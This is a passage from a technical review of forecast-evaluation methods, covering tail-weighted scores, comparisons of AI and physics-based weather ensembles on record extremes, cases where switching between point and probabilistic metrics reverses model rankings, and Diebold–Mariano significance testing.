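When the tail of interest is losses worse than a threshold $r$, the weight is 1 up to $r$ and 0 above it. The threshold-weighted CRPS then equals the ordinary CRPS with every forecast and observed value above $r$ replaced by $r$. The censored likelihood score is $-\log f(y)$ if the outcome is in the tail and $-\log(1-F(r))$ if it isn't, so a forecaster who overstates the probability of a tail loss gets a worse score every day that no such loss occurs.

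Ólafsdóttir and colleagues explain that the censored likelihood score combines two questions, namely whether the outcome crossed the threshold and, if so, by how much. For an outcome in the tail,

$$-\log f(y)=-\log F(r)-\log\frac{f(y)}{F(r)} .$$

The first term of the censored likelihood score evaluates the forecast probability of crossing the threshold, and the second evaluates the forecast distribution of losses beyond it. With a threshold of −3% in the simplified market, Model A's expected censored likelihood score is 0.338 and Model B's is 0.406. Their threshold-weighted CRPS values are 0.114 and 0.120.

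These scores also restored the correct order in the simulation with the extremist. With the threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. In the GDP data, the model with changing volatility scored better again, at 0.052 against 0.062.

Scoring each tail separately can show whether an adjustment to a forecast improves both tails or just moves probability from one to the other. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) does this for recalibration, using the censored likelihood score.

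A tail score ignores differences outside the tail, so evaluators should report an ordinary score as well. If the threshold is so far out that no outcome in the sample crosses it, both scores depend only on the forecast tail probabilities, and the forecast with the thinner tail always wins. Lerch and colleagues showed this with samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a fat right tail. They compared a normal forecast with a better one that mixed the normal and true distributions equally. As the threshold rose, significance tests based on the weighted scores increasingly favoured the normal forecast. Weighted scores don't reliably make such tests more powerful, so the main reason to use them is that they measure the part of the forecast that matters to the user.

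### Record-breaking weather

Two studies from 2026 used these methods to compare AI weather models with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Zhang and colleagues had reported that AI models underestimated record-breaking events, and did so more the further an event exceeded the old record. But the AI models they tested produced single forecasts that estimated the mean. Even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low, on average, for outcomes selected because they were extremely high.

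In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble forecasts. They set temperature thresholds from 1979–2017 data and scored forecasts for all land areas in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had Brier scores for record heat that were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble improved its score by 14%. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar results.

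They also counted how often a record was hotter than every ensemble member. This happened for 39–45% of records with the physics-based ensemble and 9–17% with WeatherNext 2. The corrected ensemble did just as well as WeatherNext 2, at 9–16%, but it forecast records about 40% more often than they occurred. The count includes only days with records, so it doesn't penalise false alarms.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. At two days ahead, all four had a better threshold-weighted CRPS, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. Three were also better for wind records, but the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, was 29% worse.

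For heat that exceeded the old record by at least two local standard deviations, the AI models' advantage grew to 55–62%. Much of this came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble had forecast such events about eight times as often as they occurred. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse on the events that did happen. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it is a different skill from predicting the events themselves. There were only 28 such events, counting each location and time separately, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave.

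Both studies found that the results depend on which dataset counts as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record cases in the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather and 795,818 in the European Centre's operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models clearly won when scored against the operational analysis. The results were mixed against ERA5, where the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for WeatherGen at three days ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 as their main reference and caution that part of the growing advantage for heat may reflect a mismatch between ERA5's climate and that of the physics-based model.

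### Training for the tails

A model can be well calibrated overall and still give unreliable probabilities for extremes. Forecasts have *tail calibration* at a threshold if outcomes exceed it as often, on average, as the forecasts imply, and if the forecast distribution above the threshold is calibrated for the outcomes that exceed it. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different training objective could produce tail calibration. They corrected three-day wind speed forecasts at 124 UK weather stations and set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded.

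One study of wind forecasts used a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that produces samples. When trained on the CRPS alone, all three were reasonably well calibrated overall but unreliable for strong winds. Training the truncated-normal network 100 times from different random starting points produced versions with almost the same CRPS but very different tail calibration, so choosing between them by CRPS would have left tail calibration largely to chance.

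One remedy added five times the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training objective, and the other added five times a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The table shows the change in each measure relative to training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Model and added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
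| Simple model, direct penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Truncated-normal network, weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Truncated-normal network, direct penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Generative network, weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |
| Generative network, direct penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |

The 187% deterioration is less serious than it sounds, because the simple model's overall calibration error started small. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. The weighted CRPS was the safer choice, since it improved tail calibration by nearly half in all three models and barely changed the ordinary CRPS. Both remedies also made tail calibration much more consistent across the 100 truncated-normal networks. The researchers had too little data to test higher thresholds, so little can be concluded about the most destructive storms.

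## Cases in which the choice of metric changed the ranking

Unlike Models A and B, real models rarely tie exactly on MAE and RMSE. One model usually has slightly better point forecasts, and it may or may not still rank first when the whole distribution is scored.

The ratio of a model's average CRPS to its MAE helps explain which of these happens. For correct normal forecasts the ratio is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, however much volatility changes from day to day. It rises when the stated spread is wrong, and it is 1 for a single-number forecast. Model A's ratio is 0.71 and Model B's is 0.76. Two models with the same ratio rank in the same order on CRPS and MAE, so the order can only change if one model's predicted distribution fits its errors better than the other's.

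### Stock prices

In *Flowz*, Vercellino (2026) tested a method that learns from a forecasting model's past errors to reshape its predictive distribution. The test used 24 US stocks, with forecasts issued on 104 dates between December 2021 and February 2026 for horizons of 5 to 160 trading days. He applied the method to four standard forecasting models. The simplest, EWMA, projects recent drift and volatility forward and gives the latest days the most weight. He also tried a plain correction, which only adjusts the centre and width of each forecast by average amounts estimated from earlier errors.

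The table shows results for EWMA and for ARIMA, a standard model that predicts a series from its past values and past forecast errors. The errors in the table are in log percentage points.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | CRPS | CRPS ÷ MAE | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA | 56.4 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 0.78 | 68.9% |
| EWMA, plain correction | 56.7 | 29.0 | 20.9 | 0.72 | 90.0% |
| EWMA, Flowz | 40.2 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 0.78 | 96.4% |
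| ARIMA | 21.1 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 0.74 | 93.7% |
| ARIMA, plain correction | 24.2 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 0.75 | 91.3% |
| ARIMA, Flowz | 26.5 | 15.2 | 11.4 | 0.75 | 94.5% |

The plain correction made EWMA 0.6% worse on both RMSE and MAE, but 7% better on the CRPS. EWMA's original intervals were far too narrow, and the correction more than doubled their average width. ARIMA's intervals were already reasonable, and both adjustments made it worse on all three error measures. Ranking by coverage alone would have favoured the corrected ARIMA, because its coverage of 91.3% is closer to 90% than 93.7% is.

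EWMA's 7% gain also depends on how the horizons are combined. At 5, 10 and 20 days, the uncorrected forecasts had the better CRPS too. The correction helped from 40 days on, and three-quarters of the net gain came from the 160-day horizon because errors there are much larger.

The study's 12 sets of forecasts form 66 pairs. RMSE and the CRPS order five of those pairs differently, and MAE and the CRPS order three differently. The gap in RMSE is at most 6% in each of the five. The sample contains only stocks that still trade, and its long forecasts overlap heavily. EWMA was also a poor model before the Flowz adjustment, and even after it, its CRPS was 74% higher than that of unadjusted ARIMA.

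Small differences in point accuracy are normal in finance because returns are hard to predict. In *FinStressTS*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 financial environments with features such as clustered volatility, fat tails and sudden jumps. Simple autoregressive models often matched or beat large neural networks on point forecasts, because more complex volatility did not make the mean more predictable. But point and probabilistic forecasting were separate tasks, so the results can't show whether the same forecasts would rank differently under a point metric and a probabilistic one.

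### Output, inflation and credit spreads

Macroeconomists often forecast with vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, credit Clark (2011) with showing that stochastic volatility is crucial when these models forecast distributions.

In a newer example, a volatility model improved the distribution much more than the point forecasts. *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity* (2026) compares models in which volatility switches between regimes with other ways of modelling volatility. One regime-switching version improved the average log score by 1.595 nats over the benchmark specification, so it typically gave the outcomes 4.9 times the density. MAE improved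 by only about 3% and RMSE by about 2%. According to the paper, one-step point forecasts are naturally similar when models use the same information and have similar conditional means. Someone who looked only at RMSE might therefore have concluded that the choice of volatility model hardly mattered. The ranking didn't change here, since the regime-switching models also beat stochastic volatility on both density and point forecast measures.

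Ferreira and colleagues did find that the ranking changed with the metric. In their model, volatility and skewness vary over time and affect the economy directly, so they can change the point forecasts as well as the shape of the distribution. They compared it with a version without skewness, using US data from 1875 on. They re-estimated both models each quarter from 1975 and forecast up to eight quarters ahead. The table shows the new model's score divided by that of the version without skewness, so values below 1 favour the new model. The CRPS in the table gives extra weight to both tails.

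| US variable | RMSE, 1 quarter | RMSE, 4 quarters | RMSE, 8 quarters | CRPS, 1 quarter | CRPS, 4 quarters | CRPS, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GNP) | 1.011 | 0.968 | 0.964 | 1.031 | 1.053 | 1.090 |
| Prices (GNP deflator) | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.819 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Corporate bond spread | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.035 | 0.843 | 0.888 | 0.950 |

For prices, the new model did better on both RMSE and CRPS, and the gain in CRPS was several times as large. For output beyond the first quarter, it had better point forecasts but mostly worse tail forecasts. For the bond spread, the extra yield that companies pay over the government, it had worse point forecasts but mostly better tail forecasts. In the UK data, however, it forecast the spread slightly better on RMSE and slightly worse on CRPS.

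These reversals are uncertain. None of the output differences in the table is statistically significant. For the US spread, the CRPS gains are significant only up to four quarters ahead and the RMSE losses only from five quarters on, so the two are never significant at the same horizon. For output four to eight quarters ahead, the new model did better on both RMSE and the ordinary log score, but not on the tail-weighted CRPS.

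A few Covid quarters can decide a log score comparison in such data. Ferreira and colleagues also compared their full model with one in which volatility and skewness vary but can't affect the economy. On a tail-weighted log score for output, the full model's cumulative advantage since 1975 was 1,085 in the paper's units. The period from early 2020 to mid-2021 contributed 1,108 of that, so without it the full model would have been slightly behind. On the tail-weighted CRPS, the full model was 1% worse over the whole sample and 4% worse during Covid, so the pandemic didn't decide the ranking. The tail-weighted log score also weights penalties by the outcome, which can reward forecasts that exaggerate the tails.

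### Weather models that learned to smooth

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, then the two leading AI weather models, in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*. Each model issues a single forecast, so the comparison needed a fair way to obtain an ensemble from each. Brenowitz and colleagues used *lagged ensembles*, which combine a model's forecasts for the same moment from different start times. This method requires only an archive of past forecasts, with no choices about how to disturb the starting conditions.

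GraphCast was more accurate than Pangu when each forecast was scored on its own, but the two models' lagged ensembles performed about equally well. This is probably because developers train some such models to minimise squared error over several successive forecast steps, which Brenowitz and colleagues found damages the ensemble's calibration.

As a simplified example, suppose the unpredictable part of tomorrow's temperature at some location has standard deviation $\sigma$. A smooth model, which always forecasts the mean, has an RMSE of $\sigma$. A realistic model, which adds its own random variation, has an RMSE of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the smooth model's RMSE is 29% lower. But an ensemble of smooth forecasts has no spread, so its CRPS equals its MAE of $0.80\,\sigma$, while a large ensemble of realistic forecasts has a CRPS of $0.56\,\sigma$. Training on squared error over several steps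 encourages smooth forecasts because the weather becomes less predictable with each step. Actual models lie between these extremes, and GraphCast's smaller errors and weaker ensemble spread could offset each other in the CRPS.

That result is dated, because newer AI models, including those in the record-weather studies, issue their own ensembles. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) handles single forecasts differently, using the same statistical method to turn every model's forecasts into distributions and then calculating the CRPS. This reduces the advantage developers gain from training a model on the error measure used in the test. AI models did far worse than physics-based ones on an older set of forecasts, but better on a newer set that includes GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Smoothing therefore does not fully explain the AI models' lead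 over the European Centre's main physics-based forecast. The measure also seems realistic, because its value for the physics-based forecast was very close to the CRPS of the Centre's actual ensemble.

### General forecasting benchmarks

*ProbTS*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), reports the CRPS and a normalised MAE for data such as electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and Wikipedia page views. Its main tables for conventional models contain 41 combinations of dataset and forecast horizon. The model with the best MAE differs from the model with the best CRPS in 15 of them, counting ties as agreement.

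Most of this evidence that the choice of metric matters comes from how the benchmark treats point models. In 13 of the 15 cases, a model that issues single numbers wins on MAE and a model that issues distributions wins on the CRPS. Among the models that issue distributions, the winner changes in only two of the 41 cases. Both involve road traffic, and the differences in MAE are tiny.

One of the 13 cases is a forecast of electricity transformer temperatures over the next 96 quarter-hours. PatchTST is a point model, so its CRPS equals its MAE, 0.272. CSDI, which generates random samples of the future, has an MAE of 0.308 and a CRPS of 0.236, a ratio of CRPS to MAE of 0.77. If someone put distributions around PatchTST's forecasts that described its errors equally well, its CRPS would be about 0.21, and it would beat CSDI on both measures. The reversal therefore shows the value of having a distribution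 at all, and is little evidence of which model has learned more about transformer temperatures.

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 190 real series, including search trends, commodity prices and exchange rates. Unequal inputs complicate the comparison, because language models received the numbers together with text about holidays, related series and recent events, while specialised time-series models received only the numbers. The paper scored point forecasts with the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which divides a model's MAE by the error of a simple baseline. TimesFM-2.5, the best of the specialised models, scored 0.645, against 0.643 for GPT-4o, 0.650 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.708 for DeepSeek-V3.

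All three language models nevertheless had a lower CRPS than the specialised models, even though DeepSeek-V3 had trailed by almost 10% in point accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the text helped the language models judge uncertainty. That is plausible, since news of an upcoming decision can make a price less certain without indicating its direction. But the language models differed from the others in both design and information, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

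### Language models and the upper tail

The choice of metric reversed the ranking in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). The researchers built a benchmark from computer-played games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. Language models read a report on the state of a game and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, territory or population at later turns. They gave the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles for each quantity, and the researchers calculated the CRPS by joining these points with straight lines.

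Among 28 models ranked by an index of general capability, the more capable ones had better CRPS at the shortest horizon, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At the longest horizon, more capable models tended to have worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.42, though the 95% interval was wide, from −0.72 to −0.02. On matching yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would exceed an earlier level, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of +0.45.

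The models might simply have been better at answering yes-or-no questions. To check this, Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the quantile forecasts for the four quantities that often decline during a game. For the same forecasts, the correlation with capability was +0.50 for the Brier score at one threshold and −0.50 for the CRPS.

For example, suppose a disease has 100 cases a week today and the question is whether weekly cases will be above 100 in two months. The true chance of an increase is 90%, with values spread evenly between 100 and 300, and the true chance of a fall is 10%, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. A cautious model has these ranges right but gives an increase only an 80% chance. A bold model correctly gives an increase a 90% chance but spreads that probability evenly between 100 and 1,100.

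| | Excess Brier score at 100 cases | Excess Brier score at 300 cases | Excess CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Bold model | 0 | 0.52 | 173 |

The bold model's probability of more than 100 cases is exactly right, so its Brier score at a threshold of 100 is the same whether it predicts 200 cases or 1,000. The Brier score at a threshold of 300 does penalize the error, because the bold model gives a 72% chance to values that can't occur. Under the CRPS, the error keeps adding to the penalty up to 1,100 cases.

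Merrill and colleagues also found the problem in the upper tail. The correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest for the 90% quantile, but barely changed for the 10% quantile. More capable models recognised growth and extended it further, which raised their upper quantiles. Each unit by which a 90% quantile exceeds the outcome adds only 0.1 to the pinball loss, but the excess can be very large when a model extrapolates exponential growth that then stops.

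They tested this explanation on simulated epidemics. The models saw 60 steps of rising infections and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, during which a public-health intervention reduced infections. The correlation between capability and performance under the CRPS was −0.62. It was +0.61 when linear growth was followed by a similar fall, so a sudden decline alone didn't cause the reversal. Negative correlations also appeared for COVID-19 cases, US house prices after 2005 and hyperinflation.

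The researchers chose those three real examples because growth had broken down in them, so they don't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence of that because they cover 1,339 seasons in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, without selecting for severity. The correlation under the CRPS was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.42 at 16 weeks, while the Brier score showed no such reversal.

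An average CRPS over exponentially growing series can depend heavily on a few very large forecasts. Merrill and colleagues left five models out of one measles chart because their average penalty exceeded 100,000 cases. Scoring the forecasts on a logarithmic scale as well would show how much of the reversal comes from those few forecasts. The errors are real however much they contribute to the reversal. In one hyperinflation forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then followed the trend and issued medians about seven million times too high.

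### Where the rankings agree

On GIFT-Eval, which averages nine quantile levels, point and distribution rankings can be almost the same. *t0* (2026) compares two of its own models with others in a group of 17 from the leaderboard, a small part of the 129 entries with complete results that *TW3Cast* (2026) counted on 14 September 2026. One model was 11th by CRPS and would have been 12th by MASE, and the other was third by both. These are only two models, and their rankings agree partly because the median is one of the nine quantiles.

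Point measures also sometimes rank models differently from one another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) ranked forecasting models by MAE and RMSE as well as by MASE and found average rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 to 0.92, which means about 4 to 6% of pairs changed order. In the stock-price study, MAE and the CRPS disagreed on 4.5% of pairs, so switching to a distribution score there changed the order about as often as switching between point measures did in this benchmark.

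Merrill and colleagues also found agreement at short horizons and on series with linear growth, where more capable models did better on both the CRPS and yes-or-no questions. For influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot much less than the worst measles outbreaks, the correlation with capability under the CRPS was slightly positive but not significant.

In these cases, no model's stated spread is far more wrong than its rivals', so the model with the better centre also has the better distribution. For normal errors, the earlier formula for the excess CRPS shows that stating half the right spread raises a model's expected CRPS by 8%, and stating twice the right spread raises it by 16%. A model whose MAE is at least 14% lower than a rival's will therefore also have the lower CRPS, as long as its stated spread is between half and twice the right size. If its MAE advantage is smaller, the ranking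 can reverse, as with EWMA. Even a larger advantage can be lost if the model states no spread, which raises its expected CRPS by 41%, or if its upper tail follows an exponential trend that ends, in which case normal errors are no longer a useful guide.

The log score reverses point rankings more easily. With normal errors and correct spreads, lowering MAE by 14% improves the log score by only 0.15 nats, while predicting half the correct spread worsens it by 0.81 nats. A volatility model that barely improves RMSE can therefore have a much better log score, and a model with clearly better point forecasts can have a worse one if its predicted spread is too narrow.

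## Sampling error, significance tests and model fitting

Some of the reversals in the macroeconomic comparisons were not statistically significant, so they may have been due to sampling error. Forecasters usually check for this with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works with any score because it uses only the differences between two models' scores.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

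The test has four steps:

1. For each forecast, subtract one model's score from the other's. Here $d_t$ is Model B's score on day $t$ minus Model A's, so a positive value favours Model A.
2. Average the differences over all $n$ forecasts to get $\bar d$.
3. Estimate how noisy that average is, allowing for correlation between nearby days:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k .$$

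4. Divide the average by its standard error:

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the sample variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the sample covariance between differences $k$ days apart. If the two models have the same expected score, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Taking the difference between the log scores of Models A and B on each day removes the effect of how hard that day was for both models to forecast. Treating the scores as two unrelated samples would require about five times as many days.

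### How many days it takes

Write $z$ for the return divided by its true standard deviation. The log score difference between Models B and A is then

$$0.805-0.4z^2\ \text{ on calm days},\qquad -0.294+0.4z^2\ \text{ on turbulent days}.$$

Because $z^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, the mean difference is 0.405 on calm days and 0.106 on turbulent ones, and the variance is $0.4^2\times2=0.32$ on both. Over all days the mean is 0.255. The gap between the two means adds $0.149^2=0.022$ to the variance, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.342}=0.585$.

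If the days are independent, the expected test statistic is about $\sqrt n\times0.255/0.585$. It reaches 1.96 when

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.585}{0.255}\right)^2\approx 20 .$$

With 20 days, the chance of a significant result is still only about one half. An 80% chance requires about 41 days, calculated by replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula.

Model C, which overstates turbulent volatility, and Model D, which overstates calm volatility, are much harder to separate. Model C's advantage averages 0.1277 on calm days and −0.0916 on turbulent days, or 0.01806 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.3862:

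$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.3862}{0.01806}\right)^2\approx 1{,}760 .$$

That is seven years of trading. In a single year of 250 days, Model D would have the better average log score about 23% of the time.

The same calculation for the CRPS gives:

| Comparison | Score | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Log score | 0.255, favours A | 0.585 | 20 |
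| A against B | CRPS | 0.080, favours A | 0.187 | 21 |
| C against D | Log score | 0.018, favours C | 0.386 | 1,760 |
| C against D | CRPS | 0.014, favours D | 0.179 | 625 |

After three years, an evaluator would probably find that Model D is significantly better on the CRPS and that the log score is inconclusive. After 20 years, both results would probably be significant, in opposite directions.

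RMSE cannot distinguish Models A and B, however much data there is, because their squared errors are identical every day. The average difference and its standard error are both zero, so the test statistic is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Clustered volatility and overlapping horizons

Treating days as independent is optimistic, because turbulence clusters. Suppose that calm and turbulent spells last 20 days on average. Model A's advantage is larger on calm days, so the score differences are correlated from one day to the next. Comparing A and B then takes about 44 days instead of 20, and comparing C and D under the log score takes about 4,300 instead of 1,760. If two models had equal expected scores and their differences were as correlated as those between A and B, a nominal 5% test that ignored the correlation would find a significant difference about 18% of the time.

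Overlapping horizons also create correlation. Five-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share four days of unknown shocks, so their errors tend to be similar. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, a common choice is $K=h-1$. *Forecaster's Dilemma* explains that this choice is justified for ideal forecasts, whose errors are unrelated once they no longer overlap, but that real forecasts may lack this property. In the example with clustered volatility, the formula would set $K=0$ for one-day forecasts and miss the correlation. An alternative is to include more lags and give distant ones less weight.

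Long horizons leave few independent outcomes, which makes the normal approximation poor. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses a standard small-sample correction. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's *t* distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With 60 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, the correction shrinks the statistic by 19%.

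Very persistent differences are a more serious problem. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found that the test can then reject far too often or have little power. It advises checking how persistent the differences are before relying on the result. In its example, which compares inflation forecasts with two naive benchmarks, the test failed because the benchmarks were so poor that their errors were persistent.

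### Estimated, nested and numerous models

Real models have estimated parameters, so a test can compare either how well the models would forecast if their parameters were known perfectly or how good the forecasts were as issued, estimation error included. The first comparison requires a correction for estimation error, which Kenneth West derived in 1996. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006) developed the second for models that are re-estimated on a window of fixed length, such as the last 500 days. A simple model can do better in this second comparison even if a more complicated one is true, because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

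The distinction matters most for *nested* models, where one is a special case of the other. For instance, GARCH becomes a constant-variance model when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero. If the variance really is constant and the estimation sample keeps growing, the two forecasts become identical. The average difference and its standard error then shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. A fixed window avoids this because estimation error never disappears. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, instead add a small random disturbance to the ratio's numerator and denominator, so evaluators don't have to test first whether the models overlap.

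Comparing many models creates false winners. If 20 models are all exactly as good as a benchmark and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one differs significantly from it at the 5% level. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) addresses this with a procedure that tests whether all the models are equally good, removes the worst if they are not, and repeats until the test no longer rejects. The remaining models, called the model confidence set, include the best model with a chosen level of confidence. If the data are uninformative, many models remain. With one year of log scores, Models C and D would usually both remain.

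### Which score detects a difference sooner

The log score and the CRPS took almost the same number of days to separate Models A and B, but this is not always so. The table shows the approximate number of days needed to separate the earlier pair of forecasts with equal variance, a standard normal and Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom.

| True distribution | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
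| Normal | 260 | 530 |
| Student's *t* | 1,500 | 500 |

When returns are normal, the log score needs half as many days as the CRPS, as we would expect from the Neyman–Pearson result. When returns follow a *t* distribution, the log score's average gap rises from 0.025 to 0.047 nats, but rare large returns make its daily differences more than four times as noisy. The CRPS differences never exceed 0.05 in absolute value, so fat tails hardly affect them.

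This doesn't contradict the Neyman–Pearson result, because the Diebold–Mariano test has to estimate its threshold from the data. The figure of 1,500 is rough because many samples contain few of the large returns that create most of the noise.

A similar pattern appeared in the *Forecaster's Dilemma* simulation that compared a normal forecast with a mixture of the normal and the true fat-tailed distribution. The test based on the ordinary CRPS picked the mixture more often than the log score test did. In the study's US data on growth and inflation, the p-values for the advantage of forecasts with changing volatility over those with constant volatility were at most 0.06 on both scores, except for the log score of GDP growth four quarters ahead, where the p-value was 0.37.

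When all the models are wrong, the scores may rank two of them in opposite orders, as with Models C and D. In that case, needing less data to reach significance is not a reason to prefer one score over the other.

### Outliers and rare losses

A single bad data point can affect the log score much more than the CRPS. With 250 days of returns, the expected test statistic for A against B is about 6.9 under the log score and 6.8 under the CRPS. If one calm day contains the unadjusted stock split from earlier, recorded as a return of −50%, the statistic falls to −0.9 under the log score but only to 6.3 under the CRPS. Under the log score, the error hides a large, real difference between the models, but it doesn't make Model B look significantly better, because the observation that moves the average also inflates the standard error.

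Genuine extremes can make the test fail in the opposite way. The *tail index* measures how fast the probability of extreme values falls, and the variance is infinite if the index is below 2. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, show that if the score differences have infinite variance, a nominal 5% test can reject a true null hypothesis up to 70% of the time, and a larger sample doesn't help.

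The log score of a normal forecast contains a squared error, and squaring an error halves its tail index. Returns with a tail index of 3 have finite variance, but they can produce log score differences with an index of 1.5, which have infinite variance. The CRPS difference between Models A and B is bounded, so its variance is finite.

As a remedy, Frederiksen and colleagues use *subsampling*, which recalculates the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and takes the critical values from the results. They applied it to risk forecasts for emerging-market exchange rates. By the standard test, a GARCH-based model beat each of nine competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer conclude that the simple rolling-window forecasts were worse than the more sophisticated models.

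Scores that evaluate only a tail use much less information. For the 1% value at risk, separating Models A and B takes about 190 days with the quantile score, more than nine times as many as with the log score. Coelho (2026) explains why in *Comparing tail forecasts*. When the outcome falls inside both forecasts' prediction intervals, the difference in their interval scores is the difference in the intervals' widths, which is known in advance. Only the misses provide new information, so their number is the effective sample size. A 250-day test of a calibrated 97.5% value at risk contains about six misses.

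If there are too few misses, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the narrower or less cautious forecast, whichever is better. That forecast has a small, steady advantage on most days, and the rare large penalties may not have occurred yet. In *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025), Coelho therefore counts significant results in favour of the wrong model separately from the test's power. Coelho compared six risk models on seven stock indices in 250-day windows. Of the significant results favouring the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one. The usual small-sample corrections don't solve the problem, but a bootstrap version of the test, which gets its critical values by resampling the data, largely solved it in Coelho's simulations.

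### Fitting a model by likelihood or CRPS

Researchers can also use a proper score to fit a model, by choosing the parameters that give the lowest average score on the training data. This is called maximum likelihood when the score is the log score and *minimum-CRPS estimation* when it is the CRPS. Wessel and colleagues point out that if the model has the right form, any strictly proper score recovers the true parameters in a large enough sample, so the choice of score makes little difference.

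In smaller samples, maximum likelihood gives more precise estimates than minimizing the CRPS. For normal data, the minimum-CRPS estimate of the standard deviation has a variance of about $0.619\,\sigma^2/n$, compared with $0.5\,\sigma^2/n$ for maximum likelihood, so it needs 24% more data for the same precision. The minimum-CRPS estimate of the mean needs only 5% more.

Maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS give different answers when the model has the wrong form. Suppose an analyst fits one normal distribution to all the returns in the simplified market. Maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 2.24, as in Model B. Minimum CRPS gives 1.88, because it is less influenced by the large returns.

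| Fitted by | Log score | CRPS | 50% interval covers | 90% interval covers | Losses beyond 1% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | **2.224** | 1.208 | 63% | 89.0% | 2.1% |
| CRPS | 2.257 | **1.201** | 56% | 84.8% | 3.6% |

The CRPS fit describes the middle of the distribution better and the tails worse. A risk manager who used it would see losses exceed the 1% value at risk more than three times as often as intended.

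Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found the same trade-off in weather forecasts. They used the mean and spread of a 50-member European ensemble to predict temperature distributions at 11 stations in central Europe, up to 96 hours ahead. For each of the 311 combinations of station and forecast time with data, they fitted separate regressions with normal, logistic and Student's *t* distributions by both methods, then tested the forecasts on data left out of the fitting.

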